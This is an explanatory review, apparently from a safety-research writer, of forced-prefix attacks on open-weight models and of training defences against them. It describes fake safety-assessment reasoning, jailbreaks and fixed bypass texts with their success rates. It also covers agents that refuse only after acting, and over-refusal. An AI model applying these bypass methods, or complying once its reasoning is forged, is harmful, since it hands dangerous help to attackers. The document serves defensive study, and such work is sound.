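Without its reasoning stage, gpt-oss-120b was many times more likely to comply. Reasoning made the other two models less safe, probably because they set out harmful material while working through the request. When Struppek and colleagues placed prefixes in the reasoning stages of the DeepSeek, Qwen3, GLM and Kimi models, successful attacks typically produced harmful content almost entirely within the reasoning, and the final answer was often a refusal. The researchers rightly counted these replies as successful attacks, because the material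 was usually well organised, with numbered steps or working code, and anyone running the model themselves can read all of it. A reasoning stage therefore protects a model only if the model's training also governs what it writes in that stage.

Arena found a similar pattern when it tested agents. 凤凰网科技 reports that models went along with the dangerous request in 26.9% of runs that began with an action, but in only 2.1% of runs that began with text. This does not prove that writing first makes a model safer, because the text may have been the refusal itself. In 29.5% of cases, the model eventually refused but had already acted, so the refusal may have come too late to prevent harm.

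### Skipped reasoning and counterfeit reasoning

Some evidence suggests that developers can make the reasoning harder to skip. When Struppek and colleagues tried to bypass the reasoning stage in Alibaba's Qwen3-2507 and Qwen3-Next models, the models mostly reasoned anyway. This behavior gives a model some protection against a user who only edits the format of the conversation.

gpt-oss-120b has less protection against a user who writes its reasoning for it. The researchers wrote an opening that imitated the model's own safety assessments and placed it in the reasoning stage, and the model continued reasoning from there. Although they had done little to refine the wording, the attack succeeded 92.2% of the time, compared with 17.3% for the best of the 23 general-purpose kinds of prefix in the same position. The replies were also longer, averaging 2,912 tokens, compared with 1,754 for the general-purpose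 prefixes with the reasoning stage left empty.

Qwen3-Next Thinking resisted general-purpose prefixes better than any other model in the comparison except gpt-oss-120b with its reasoning intact. A custom prefix raised the attack success rate from 32.4% to 54.8%, and cutting the reasoning short afterwards raised it to 83.8%.

The 32.4% figure may understate the model's vulnerability, because it counts only replies that both judges considered harmful, and the judges often disagreed on this model. By gpt-oss-safeguard's scores alone, the best single kind succeeded on 87.7% of requests and the any-kind rate was 95.5%. By Qwen3Guard's labels alone, the rates were 97.2% and 100%. The judges do not flag everything, since on 115 plain requests they flagged only 3.4% and 9.5%. The model is clearly more resistant than its Instruct counterpart when both judges have to agree, but how much more is uncertain.

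The same caution applies to gpt-oss-120b, but less strongly. For prefixes in the reasoning stage, Qwen3Guard alone gives an any-kind rate of 84.4%, compared with the joint figure of 25.1%. But Qwen3Guard also flagged at least one reply to 46.9% of the requests without any prefix, whereas gpt-oss-safeguard did so for 7.8%. Qwen3Guard may well be flagging reasoning that discusses the harmful subject before the model refuses. Gpt-oss-safeguard alone gives an any-kind rate of 40.2%, which still makes gpt-oss-120b much more resistant than the other models.

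### What the attacker loses by skipping the reasoning

Leaving out the reasoning makes a model less capable as well as less safe. Struppek and colleagues gave gpt-oss-120b harmless problems with forced prefixes and an empty reasoning stage. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, the model normally answered 96.2% correctly, but almost all kinds of prefix lowered its accuracy by between 10 and 54 percentage points. The three kinds most successful at obtaining harmful answers lowered it by 17.4, 33.9 and 37.7 points. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, accuracy fell from 70.3% by an average of 14.8 points.

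This loss provides some accidental protection, because an attacker who needs the model to solve a hard problem gets a much weaker assistant. But many harmful requests, including most of those in the study, call for facts rather than reasoning, so the loss may not matter to the attacker. The loss can also be small. The custom opening that preserved the reasoning stage lowered scores by only 4.8 points on MATH-500 and 4.1 on GPQA Diamond, and the Qwen3-Next models, which kept reasoning under attack, lost little or nothing on MATH-500 with most kinds of prefix.

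An attacker who could use every kind of prefix did roughly as well as one using abliterated versions of the same models, so for many purposes an attacker doesn't need to edit the weights.

### Tests of newer models

The models in the February study are no longer the strongest open-weight models. FAR.AI has since tested two successors, and neither shows much improvement.

Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026), in *Security Stress Test*, examined DeepSeek-V4-Pro in May 2026 with requests about weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and terrorism. The model refused every request that they put to it directly. They then tried three separate attacks:

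| Attack on DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Success rate | Attacker's time |
|---|---|---|
| Published jailbreak for an earlier DeepSeek model | 100% | 15 minutes |
| False claim of special authority | 99.6% | 45 minutes |
| Forced prefix imitating a safety assessment | 99.6% | 150 minutes |

The forced prefix took the longest of the three to prepare and was no more successful than the others. The attack also relied on access to the system message, the standing instructions that precede a conversation, so the prefix may not account for all of its success. A perfect defence against forced prefixes would have left this model just as vulnerable to a jailbreak that anyone could copy from social media. This limits how much protection such defences can provide on their own, though it isn't a reason to reject them.

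All three attacks used DeepSeek's official service, which accepted prewritten openings even though DeepSeek could have rejected them. Struppek and colleagues point out that once a working attack is circulating, nobody can patch the copies people have already downloaded.

In November 2026 the same group tested Kimi K3.1 Pro, a very large model from Moonshot AI. Moonshot had reduced the model's hacking ability before release, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) reports that the model complied with 0.3% of direct requests for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. With a forced prefix, it gave harmful help on up to 99.4% of requests, and the attack worked in every threat domain tested.

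The Kimi result came from using the same short text every time. It shows that an opening can be highly effective without being specific to the request, even though openings that named the request's subject did far better than generic ones in the February study. Once someone with skill has found such a text, an attacker can reuse it without any skill instead of writing a new opening for each request. Using a single text also means that the 99.4% rate can't come from trying 115 different prefixes on each request, as the any-kind rates partly do.

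Kimi K3.1 Pro also did well in Arena's test of plain requests, complying in 8.4% of runs, the second-lowest rate among the 15 open-weight models, as 凤凰网科技 reports. Arena used different requests and tested the model as an agent, so the two tests are not directly comparable. Still, a buyer who chose Kimi for its low compliance rate would not have learned from that ranking that a few fixed words could undo its refusals.

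*Toward a safer future* (Artificial Analysis, 1 December 2026) introduces a more demanding public ranking. Its index rewards models for both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, so a model cannot score well by refusing everything. One of its five components tests whether refusals hold up under common adversarial techniques. Artificial Analysis runs open-weight models locally and without safety classifiers, as an attacker would. But the index merges all five components into one score, so it does not show how a model fares against forced prefixes.

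## Training on harmful openings that end in refusal

Ordinary refusal training almost never includes replies that start harmfully and then switch to a refusal. The most direct remedy is to write such replies, which Qi and colleagues call safety recovery examples, and train on them. In tests on small models, this training cut the success rate of short forced prefixes from about half of requests to a few percent. The protection is built into the weights, but it weakens as the forced prefix gets longer, and a user can still delete a refusal and try again.

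### How a safety recovery example works

Each example needs a harmful request, a harmful answer and a refusal. Qi and colleagues collected 256 harmful requests and had Llama-2-7B-Chat write the refusals. They fine-tuned a copy of the same model until it stopped refusing, then used it to write the harmful answers. During training, a program picks a number k, keeps the first k tokens of the harmful answer and puts the refusal directly after them. The model learns to produce the refusal after those k tokens.

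Suppose the request asks how to break into a house, and the harmful answer opens by announcing a list. If k is 8, the training text is the request, the assistant header, the first eight tokens of the harmful answer, which end partway through the first item, and then a complete refusal. The switch from harmful answer to refusal is incoherent, which Qi and colleagues see as an advantage because ordinary training data lacks such text. The next time the same request comes up in training, k might be 0, which gives an ordinary refusal, or 70, which gives a refusal after several sentences of harmful text.

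A model trained only on refusals could become less useful, so Qi and colleagues mixed in harmless requests x′ with the original model's own answers y′. Training minimises

α × E[ −log P(r | x, h₁, …, hₖ) ] + (1 − α) × E[ −log P(y′ | x′) ]

where E is an average over the examples and, in the first term, over k as well. The quantity −log P is a penalty that is zero when the model is certain to produce the target text and grows as the text becomes less likely. The harmful opening appears only to the right of the bar, so the model learns to respond to it but not to write it. The second term keeps the model's answers to harmless requests close to what they were. Qi and colleagues set α to 0.2 and put 16 harmful requests and 64 harmless ones in each batch.

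The value of k is 0 half the time and is otherwise drawn uniformly from 1 to 100. Ten passes through the 256 examples take only 160 weight updates, so the method takes little compute.

Ordinary refusal training mostly affects how a response opens, while recovery examples, which follow a harmful opening with a refusal, affect how it continues. The probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to one, so making a refusal more likely after a harmful opening makes a harmful continuation less likely. The training update is also large at that point, because an ordinary model assigns a low probability to a refusal there.

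### Results on short prefixes

Qi and colleagues tested the model with harmful answers from a different source, a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo. The table shows how often the attack succeeded on Llama-2-7B-Chat.

| Forced tokens | Before recovery training | After |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 10 | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| 20 | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| 40 | 57.0% | 4.5% |

The training made the model only slightly less useful. In a standard comparison with an older OpenAI model, judges preferred the trained model's answers 49.5% of the time, down from 51.8% before training. The training also helped against attacks that don't tamper with the reply. An automated search for text to add to the request succeeded on 19.0% of AdvBench requests, down from 65.6%.

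All four prefix lengths are within the range used in training, 1 to 100 tokens, so the table doesn't show how the model handles longer prefixes. Qi and colleagues also had to add the examples to a finished model because they had no access to Meta's training data. They consider this worse than including the examples from the start.

### Why preference training did worse

Many developers train refusals with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of replies to the same request, one preferred and one rejected. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) found in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization* that DPO protected models against forced prefixes less well than supervised training on recovery examples did.

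Let R(r) be the refusal's current probability divided by its probability before training, and let R(h) be the same ratio for the harmful answer. The size of DPO's corrections is proportional to

R(h)ᵝ / ( R(r)ᵝ + R(h)ᵝ )

where β is a constant, 0.5 in these experiments. The fraction starts at one half. Suppose training makes the harmful answer 10,000 times less likely and leaves the refusal's probability unchanged. The fraction falls to about 0.01, and learning almost stops. For an answer of 100 tokens, this only requires each token to become about 9% less likely. DPO can therefore satisfy its objective without making refusals more likely, whereas supervised training keeps correcting the model until the refusal itself is likely. Zhao and colleagues' measurements agree with this account. After a harmful opening, the DPO model gave the words of a refusal a lower probability than the original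 model did.

Their own method, dual-objective optimisation for refusal (DOOR), keeps the recovery examples and adds a term that makes the harmful answer less likely:

−log P(r | x, h₁, …, hₖ) − (2/β) × log σ( −β × log R(h) )

The function σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The added term's effect shrinks once the harmful answer has become much rarer, which prevents the training from damaging the model. Like Qi and colleagues, Zhao and colleagues mix in ordinary examples.

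A weighted version, W-DOOR, concentrates on the tokens where the reply turns to refusal. Each refusal token gets the weight

( P*(token) / P₀(token) )^(1/τ)

where P₀ is the original model's probability, P* is that of a model with stronger safety training, and τ is 5. A token that the safer model considers 32 times as likely gets a weight of 2, because the fifth root of 32 is 2. Words such as "cannot" tend to get high weights, while words that would appear in any reply do not.

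The table shows the results for forced prefixes of 3 to 25 tokens, along with refusals on XSTest, which measures over-refusal with harmless requests that sound dangerous.

| Training | Attack success, Llama-3-8B | Attack success, Gemma-2-2B | XSTest refusals, Llama | XSTest refusals, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 54.7% | 34.6% | 40.9% | 42.2% |
| DPO | 21.0% | 6.0% | 45.6% | 43.8% |
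| Supervised recovery examples | 7.1% | 1.0% | 39.6% | 40.0% |
| DOOR | 5.5% | 0.9% | 40.7% | 40.7% |
| W-DOOR | 3.4% | 0.5% | 44.0% | 44.0% |

Most of the improvement comes from the recovery examples. The additions halve the remaining failure rate on both models, but that is only a few percentage points on Llama and half a point on Gemma. W-DOOR also made both models refuse more of the XSTest requests.

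### Teaching the switch at every position

A recovery example teaches one switch from harm to refusal, at the point where the program cut the answer. *Decoupled refusal training* (DeRTa), which Yuan and colleagues introduced in *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe* (2024), teaches the switch at every position in the harmful answer. Its objective for harmful requests is

−log P(r | x, h₁, …, hₖ) − Σₜ log P("sorry" | x, h₁, …, hₜ₋₁)

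The first term is an ordinary recovery example, except that k can be anything up to the full length of the harmful answer. The second trains the model to give "sorry" a high probability as the next word at every token of the answer, so a 300-token answer provides 300 training targets instead of one.

Yuan and colleagues trained Llama-3-70B on each part separately and judged the replies by hand. They did not run a standard test of forced prefixes, but one of their attacks is closely related. It removes the special tokens that mark conversation turns, so that the model treats a harmful passage as a document to complete. Another attack hides the harmful request in unfinished code, and the harm becomes apparent only as the model fills in the code.

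| Training | Document completion | Code completion |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusal training | 95.0% | 86.0% |
| Recovery examples only | 25.0% | 88.0% |
| "Sorry" at every position only | 5.0% | 28.0% |
| Both | 4.0% | 21.5% |

Recovery examples helped a great deal against attacks that resembled the training data, but not at all when the harmful content took an unfamiliar form. Training the model to switch to refusal at every position helped in both cases. The number of positions trained may not be the only reason, since the second loss term also teaches the model one very simple response that it can give anywhere.

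A model that refuses late could still do damage if it gives half the instructions first. Yuan and colleagues therefore rescored their results, counting a reply as safe only if it contained no harmful steps. The figures barely changed, so the model usually stopped before giving anything useful.

### Backtracking

A model can retract what it has written instead of refusing in the middle of a sentence. Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024), in *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, added a reset token to the model's vocabulary. When the model produces this token, the software shows the user only the text that follows. The earlier text stays in the model's input, where it may help the model recognise what to avoid.

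The supervised examples are like Qi and colleagues', but with a reset token between the harmful opening and the refusal. A guard model checks that the text before each token is harmful. After supervised training alone, the Llama-3-8B model reset in only 0.2% of its replies to the safety tests, compared with 49.9% after DPO.

This seems to contradict Zhao and colleagues, who found DPO to be the weaker method. The difference may come from the pairs of replies. In backtracking, the preferred reply is a harmful opening followed by the reset token and a safe answer, and the rejected reply is the harmful answer that the opening came from. Both start with the same words, so the probability of those words cancels out of the comparison, and the model is trained only on what comes next. Zhao and colleagues analyzed pairs in which one reply refuses from the start, and DPO can separate those without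 teaching the model to recover from a harmful opening.

Backtracking reduced the success rate of forced-prefix attacks from 85.0% to 2.6% on Llama-3-8B and from 50.4% to 11.6% on Gemma-2-2B. Both models reset in more than 90% of these attacks.

*Backtracking for Safety* (2025) points out that discarding a whole reply is wasteful when one sentence in several pages is unsafe. In *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback*, Sel, Keshava and colleagues (2026) have the model state how many tokens to retract. They insert harmful passages into good answers, train the model to retract them, and then use reinforcement learning on the model's own output. The model earns 1 point for a retraction that leaves a safe and useful reply, loses 0.5 for an unnecessary retraction, and loses 1 for a harmful reply with no retraction. On Llama and Gemma models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, attacks that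 placed malicious text after a harmless beginning succeeded 68% to 81% of the time before this training and 3% to 7% after. Scores on general knowledge and mathematics hardly changed.

These methods depend on the software that runs the model. In Sel and colleagues' system, the model writes a command to erase text, and a separate program removes that text before the user sees it. Zhang, Chi and colleagues likewise assume that the model runs behind a service that prevents users from changing the reset token's probability. Someone who runs the model themselves can ignore the erase command or change that probability.

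An attacker who ignores the retraction token can read the retracted text, but the model still writes a safe reply afterward. Blocking the token weakens the defense more. When Sel and colleagues blocked the retraction commands, the success rate of plain harmful requests rose from 1% to 18%, not far below the 24% for a model without the training. Blocking might have a larger effect under a forced prefix, where Zhang, Chi and colleagues found that the model reset almost every time. An ordinary recovery-trained model has no single token to block, although DeRTa's reliance on "sorry" may give it a milder form of the same weakness.

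### Deep prefixes

*Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest evidence that recovery training has a limited range. The paper proposes its own defence, which checks the reply while the model is generating it. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues fine-tuned a GPT model to answer harmful requests at length, then forced Gemma-2-9B to start its replies with the first 500 tokens of those answers. They counted a reply as a refusal if a stock refusal phrase appeared within the next 50 tokens.

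| Source of requests | Refusals without recovery training | Refusals with recovery training |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 0.4% | 58.1% |
| JailbreakBench | 0.0% | 56.0% |
| HEx-PHI | 1.3% | 47.0% |
| StrongREJECT | 0.0% | 61.3% |

The recovery-trained model refused about 90% of the time after 100 forced tokens and about half the time after 500. Recovery examples of this kind put the refusal somewhere in the first hundred tokens. If the model had learned to refuse only within that range, it would have refused about as rarely after 500 tokens as the untrained model did, so it had learned something more general.

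The test has the same limits as Kwon's search for stock phrases. Someone who already has 500 tokens of a harmful answer also may not need another model to continue it, though they might want a stronger model to finish what a weaker one began. The opening may not need to contain much, either. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues got Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 to continue from openings of 100 to 200 tokens with only generic or placeholder content.

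They conclude that recovery training starts an arms race. The developer trains the model to recover from harmful prefixes up to some length, the attacker writes a longer one, and the refusal rate collapses again. They also see a conflict between recovery examples, which reward the model for breaking off, and ordinary examples, which reward it for continuing smoothly.

Developers can defend against longer injected prefixes by training on longer ones. DeRTa already does this, since its cut points and its training to say "sorry" cover the full length of each harmful answer. A model's maximum input length also limits how long a prefix can be. But results for reasoning models suggest that the length of the training prefixes is only part of the problem. *Self-ReSET* (2026) compares two ways of training a model to recover from unsafe reasoning. RECAP uses misleading openings to the reasoning that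 another model wrote, while Self-ReSET uses the model's own unsafe reasoning. The table gives safety scores out of 100 when the attacker forces the first 50 tokens of an unsafe line of reasoning and when the attacker forces all of it.

| Model | RECAP, 50 tokens | RECAP, all | Self-ReSET, 50 tokens | Self-ReSET, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DS-Qwen-7B | 38.9 | 14.5 | 74.8 | 39.7 |
| DS-Llama-8B | 72.4 | 40.7 | 82.1 | 63.4 |
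| Qwen3-8B | 60.4 | 40.6 | 87.7 | 81.1 |

Both methods became less effective as the prefix grew, but Self-ReSET declined very little on Qwen3-8B. The comparison favours it somewhat, because the forced reasoning in the test came from the model itself, as in Self-ReSET's training. Even so, the results suggest that training on examples closer to what the model would write can help it recover after longer prefixes. Longer training prefixes probably also increase the length at which the defence fails, which has some value because the attacker must supply more text. None of these results shows a depth beyond which a model refuses reliably.

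### Unfamiliar openings

A forced prefix can differ from the training data in style as well as depth. Recovery examples usually begin with the start of an openly harmful answer, but many of the openings that worked best against current models look different. Those that worked against gpt-oss-120b, for instance, imitated the model's own safety assessments. A model that has learned to stop after harmful instructions may not stop after a prefix that reads like a careful judgement that the request is allowed.

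In DeRTa's code-completion test, recovery examples alone made no difference. Zhang, Chi and colleagues found a similar problem with backtracking, where long attack prompts in the style of handwritten jailbreaks still succeeded 37% of the time on Llama and 60% on Gemma. They suggest this is because the prompts bear little resemblance to the training data. Yuan and colleagues' model, however, stayed safe on every request when given an opening that first apologised and then promised to answer anyway.

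Developers can train on a wider range of openings. *INSEP* draws from a pool of 86, ranging from terse phrases to headings and code blocks, and tests on openings outside the pool. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026), which uses a different training objective, builds 23 openings for each request from FAR.AI's list of attack styles. Tests also need openings unlike those used in training. *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) generates its training and test prefixes by the same procedure, with the same fixed first sentence, so good results there would be weak evidence that the defense works against other openings.

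A defence might also generalise to forced prefixes without training on them. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) tested this with a method designed to defend against attacks in the prompt. Across five models, the average success rate of forced prefixes fell from 49.6% to 21.7%, but the rate on Llama-3-8B stayed above 83%. The paper concludes that some models may still need explicit training on forced prefixes.

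### Over-refusal and legitimate prefixes

A model that has learned to break off harmful replies may also break off harmless ones. How often this happens varies greatly between studies. Yuan and colleagues found that DeRTa raised over-refusal on XSTest from 18.8% to 64.0%. Ordinary recovery examples, however, slightly lowered the refusal rate for both of Zhao and colleagues' models. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues also measured a lower rate on Gemma-2-9B, at 12.8% with recovery training and 14.0% without it.

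Zhao and colleagues suggest that this happens because a random cut sometimes falls before the answer has become harmful, so the model learns to refuse after a few harmless words. DeRTa may be especially prone to this, because it trains the model to say "sorry" at every position, including the first few. Checking each cut with a guard model, as Zhang, Chi and colleagues do, should reduce the problem. They also train on pairs in which the rejected reply resets after a safe opening, and their models almost never reset on ordinary tasks.

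Yuan and colleagues reduced over-refusal from 64.0% to 18.0% by adding 200 borderline examples to the training data, but the average success rate of their attacks rose from 8.8% to 13.2%. They took the examples from XSTest and measured over-refusal on the rest of it, so the improvement may be smaller on other borderline requests.

Recovery training may also cause problems for programmers who force prefixes for legitimate reasons. They need the model to continue an opening it didn't write, and recovery training teaches it to break off from some of these openings. The ordinary examples in the training mix offer some protection, because learning to predict each token of a harmless answer from the tokens before it teaches the model to continue that answer from any point. This covers openings that look like normal replies, but perhaps not an unusual data format or the first line of a crime novel.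 Benchmarks such as XSTest don't measure this problem, because they let the model start its own reply. A developer would have to rerun them with harmless forced prefixes.

*Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* addresses a related problem by training the model to override two kinds of misleading reasoning. Half of the training data starts with such reasoning, which is unsafe when the request is harmful and overcautious when the request is harmless. Because the model has to override both kinds, it cannot succeed by refusing whenever an opening looks strange.

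### Trying again after a refusal

Someone who runs the model locally can delete the refusal and sample another reply as often as they like, so a low attack success rate per attempt overstates the protection.

Zhang, Chi and colleagues measured this for plain requests, without forced prefixes. On a single random sample, the backtracking models gave unsafe replies to 2.8% of requests (Llama) and 7.6% (Gemma). Over ten samples, they gave at least one unsafe reply to 16% and 39%, compared with 66% and more than 80% for the models without backtracking. If the samples had been independent, the backtracking figures would have been about 25% and 55%, so these models refused some requests quite consistently. The researchers consider the remaining risk too high.

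The same reasoning shows why depth matters so much. Five-token prefixes succeeded 2.8% of the time against Qi and colleagues' trained model, so if attempts were independent, an attacker would need about 36 on average. After 500 forced tokens, the recovery-trained Gemma failed to refuse 42% of AdvBench requests, so under the same assumption, getting past the refusal would take two or three attempts on average. Some requests would take far more, but a program can make dozens of attempts in minutes.

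The user can also add whatever the model wrote before refusing to the forced prefix and try again. He gains nothing if the model refuses at once, but if it first writes another harmful paragraph, the next attempt starts from a longer prefix, where recovery training is weaker. How early the model refuses therefore matters as well as how often, which favours DeRTa's approach of training the model to switch to refusal at every position.

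### Larger models and further training

In 2024, Yuan and colleagues used DeRTa to improve the safety of models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, whereas *Self-ReSET* and the study by Sel and colleagues, both from 2026, tested no model larger than 9 billion. On Meta's refusal-trained version of Llama-3-70B, DeRTa reduced the success rate of the document-completion attack from 90.0% to 5.5%, while scores on tests of usefulness fell by up to about three points. Size doesn't seem to be an obstacle in this range, but the leading open-weight models are larger, and many of them reason before they answer.

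Outsiders can't easily tell whether a developer has trained a model on recovery examples. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues call Claude Sonnet 4 "deeply aligned", but the label is theirs, not Anthropic's, and the model refused less than 25% of the time after 100 forced tokens. Moonshot AI either left such examples out of Kimi K3.1 Pro's training or included them, but they failed to protect the model against the short fixed text that FAR.AI found in November 2026.

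A developer who does use these examples should probably add them late in training. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues fine-tuned the recovery-trained Gemma on harmless instructions, and after only 50 steps its refusal rate at 100 forced tokens dropped from 90% to 10%. Qi and colleagues found the training more durable, but they tested plain requests rather than forced prefixes. After fine-tuning on a harmless summarisation task, their model gave harmful answers to 2.1% of requests, compared with 23.4% for the same model without recovery training. A user who adapts a downloaded model to an ordinary task may therefore keep its normal refusals but lose its ability to recover, without noticing or intending it.

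## Training the model to answer as if the opening were absent

Consistency training uses the model's own response to the request, so nobody has to write refusals or decide where they should interrupt a harmful answer, as they do for recovery examples. Without a forced prefix, the model would usually begin its reply to a harmful request with a refusal, and the training pushes it to begin that refusal at every point along the prefix. In a small test, this removed the entire measured effect of forced prefixes on two models. Other methods change how the network represents harm or refusal, often without using forced prefixes in training. Their results range from near-complete protection to a model that is easier to attack than before.

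### The target and the loss

Consistency training gives a model two versions of an input that differ only in something that should not affect the answer, and penalises differences between its responses. Researchers first used it on problems such as flattery, where a model changes a correct answer because the user has suggested a wrong one. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* applies it to forced prefixes by pairing a request alone with the same request followed by a forced prefix.

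Let P₀ be the untouched model, P the model in training, and ŷ₁, …, ŷₖ a forced prefix for the harmful request x. Training minimises

(1/k) × Σⱼ KL( P₀(· | x) ‖ P(· | x, ŷ₁, …, ŷⱼ) ) + 0.1 × E[ −log P(r | x′) ]

where j runs from 0 to k − 1. The program runs P₀ on the request alone and stores its probabilities for the first token of the reply. It then runs P on the request and prefix together, and compares P's prediction at each position with the stored one. The target never changes. After three forced tokens or thirty, the model should be as likely to start a refusal as it was before the reply began.

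Suppose the next token can only start a refusal or continue the harmful answer. The untouched model gives these outcomes probabilities of 98% and 2%. Partway through the prefix, the model in training gives them 5% and 95%. The divergence at that position is

0.98 × ln(0.98 / 0.05) + 0.02 × ln(0.02 / 0.95) ≈ 2.84 nats

where a nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms. If training raises the probability of refusal to 90%, the divergence falls to about 0.05 and there is little left to correct.

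The second term in the loss, which has a small weight, is ordinary refusal training on refusals r to a separate set of requests x′. It is meant to stop the model from becoming consistent by complying every time. The fixed target already prevents this where the untouched model refuses, but where the untouched model tends to comply, the first term alone would preserve that behaviour.

Consistency training is closely related to Yuan and colleagues' DeRTa, which trains a model to output "sorry" at every position in a harmful answer. If the target gave "sorry" a probability of one, the divergence at each position would reduce to −log P("sorry" | x, ŷ₁, …, ŷⱼ), which is DeRTa's penalty. Consistency training instead targets whatever openings the model would normally use. Both methods provide a training signal well into a harmful reply, where scoring whole replies should provide almost none, according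 to Young's analysis.

The divergence term covers only the first token of a refusal and relies on the model to complete the rest. This is probably safe, since even base models tend to continue an apology once it has begun. The sum also stops one step early, at the prediction of the final forced token, while an attacker exploits the prediction of the token after it. Training on prefixes of many lengths should make this gap unimportant.

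The study trains a small set of added weights, called an adapter, and switches it off to obtain P₀. A developer using this method would have to merge the adapter into the published weights, because users could otherwise leave it out.

### Why matching activations gives no training signal

Consistency training can compare the network's internal computations instead of its predictions. The study separately tried matching the activations passed between layers, the attention weights, and the activations inside the layers' feed-forward blocks. These methods can work well against attacks in the prompt. On Gemma-3-27B, matching attention weights cut the success rate of ClearHarm's harmful requests from 49% to 24%, while the rate was 51% with prediction matching.

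For forced prefixes the ranking reverses, for the same reason that a monitor of the prompt is immune to the attack. If hᵢ is the activation at position i, then for every position in the prompt

hᵢ(x, ŷ) = hᵢ(x), so ‖ hᵢ(x, ŷ) − hᵢ(x) ‖² = 0

whatever the prefix contains. The loss is zero before training starts, and any change in how the model processes the prompt can only increase it. Text that an attacker adds before or around the request does alter the activations over the request, which is why the same comparison is useful there.

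Matching activations inside the reply would not directly solve the problem, because the version without a prefix has no tokens there to match. The prediction loss avoids this by comparing every position along the prefix with the start of the reply.

### Results on 50 attacks

The researchers trained the models on 23 prefixes for each ClearHarm request, then tested them on 50 request-prefix pairs built from AdvBench. GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, judged whether each reply refused or complied. The study reports excess compliance, the compliance rate with the prefix minus the rate without it.

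| What training matched | Excess compliance, Llama-3.1-8B | Excess compliance, Gemma-3-27B | MMLU score, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 52% | 36% | 0.594 |
| Predictions | 0% | 0% | 0.586 |
| Activations between layers | 50% | 80% | 0.506 |
| Attention weights | 46% | 36% | 0.586 |
| Predictions and feed-forward activations | 0% | 0% | 0.592 |

Matching predictions barely changed scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. Matching activations between layers harmed both models. The argument about identical activations explains why this method failed to help, but not why it made Gemma worse. A loss that starts at zero should leave a model roughly unchanged, so something else in the training run probably caused the damage.

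Fifty pairs are enough to show that the method had a large effect, but too few to show that the attack no longer works. If an attack fails 50 times out of 50, its true success rate could still be almost 6%, at the 95% confidence level. If the true rate were 1%, the model would pass all 50 tests about 60% of the time, but an attacker who tried 115 prefixes on each request, as Struppek and colleagues did, would succeed on up to 69% of requests if the attempts were independent.

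Another limitation of excess compliance is that it is zero whenever the prefix makes no difference, even if the model complies either way. Elsewhere in the study, the untouched Gemma model complied with about half of the ClearHarm requests, so a defence that only restores its normal behaviour would still leave it complying with many of them. The refusal term may reduce this compliance, but excess compliance cannot show whether it did, because it is only the difference between two rates.

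### Harmless and deep prefixes

The divergence term does not distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. Applied to the earlier request to compare three apples, it would train the model to ignore a forced table header and open with its usual friendly sentence. The study used harmful requests, so the model may have learned to disregard prefixes only in those cases. The results for this defence include no test of harmless prefixes, and MMLU barely measures how the model handles them. To train the model to keep following prefixes when the request is harmless, a developer could add harmless requests with prefixes to the training data and use the untouched model's prediction after the prefix as the target.

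The results don't cover deep prefixes either. Using the same target at every position might teach the model a general rule to answer the request regardless of what follows the assistant header. But recovery training also protected models against prefixes longer than those in its examples, and that protection still weakened with depth. Without a test on prefixes of several hundred tokens, there is no good reason to assume that consistency training does better.

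The method might suit reasoning models, whose replies normally begin with reasoning. The same loss would train such a model to start reasoning from the beginning after an attacker's fake safety assessment. This remains untested, because neither model in the prefix experiment has a reasoning stage.

### Giving refusal several independent routes

A different approach starts from the finding that refusal in many models depends largely on one internal direction. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* compares this to a safety system with a single point of failure. It trains the model to refuse in several ways, so that an attack that suppresses one leaves others working.

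Training proceeds in ten rounds. In each round, the researchers search for a direction whose removal stops the current model from refusing, and add it to the directions from earlier rounds. They then remove all of these directions from the model's activations while training it to refuse harmful requests. If the columns of Q are perpendicular unit vectors that span the directions found so far, each activation h becomes

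h − Q Qᵀ h

at every layer and token. The model can no longer use its earlier ways of refusing, so it has to develop another. A second loss term keeps its answers to harmless requests close to the original model's.

This produced redundancy in Llama-3-8B. Removing all ten directions from the trained model raised the success rate of harmful requests from 0% to only 1%. In a model trained with only the newest direction removed in each round, removing all the directions raised the success rate to 97%. The full method also cut the average success rate of six kinds of prompt attack on Llama-3-8B from 10.9% to 0.5%.

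When the researchers forced the first 5 to 25 tokens of an agreeable reply, Llama-3-8B still complied 83.5% to 87.5% of the time. Llama-3-8B accounts for most of the 21.7% average attack success rate that remained across the five models, since the other four averaged about 6%. The rate for the two smaller Gemma 2 models and Qwen2.5-14B was at or below 5.5% at every prefix length.

Five forced tokens were enough to make the model comply, even though it could still refuse after losing ten refusal directions. This is much less surprising if forced prefixes work mainly through ordinary continuation, as Kwon concluded, than if they work mainly by suppressing refusal directions. A model can have many ways to refuse a request and still use none of them once a harmful answer has started.

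*INSEP* provides further evidence from ReFAT, a related method that trains a model to keep refusing while one refusal direction is missing. On a harm scale from 0 to 1, the untouched Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.101 under forced prefixes, while the version trained with ReFAT scored 0.528. The ReFAT training apparently made the model much easier to attack with forced prefixes.

### Circuit breakers

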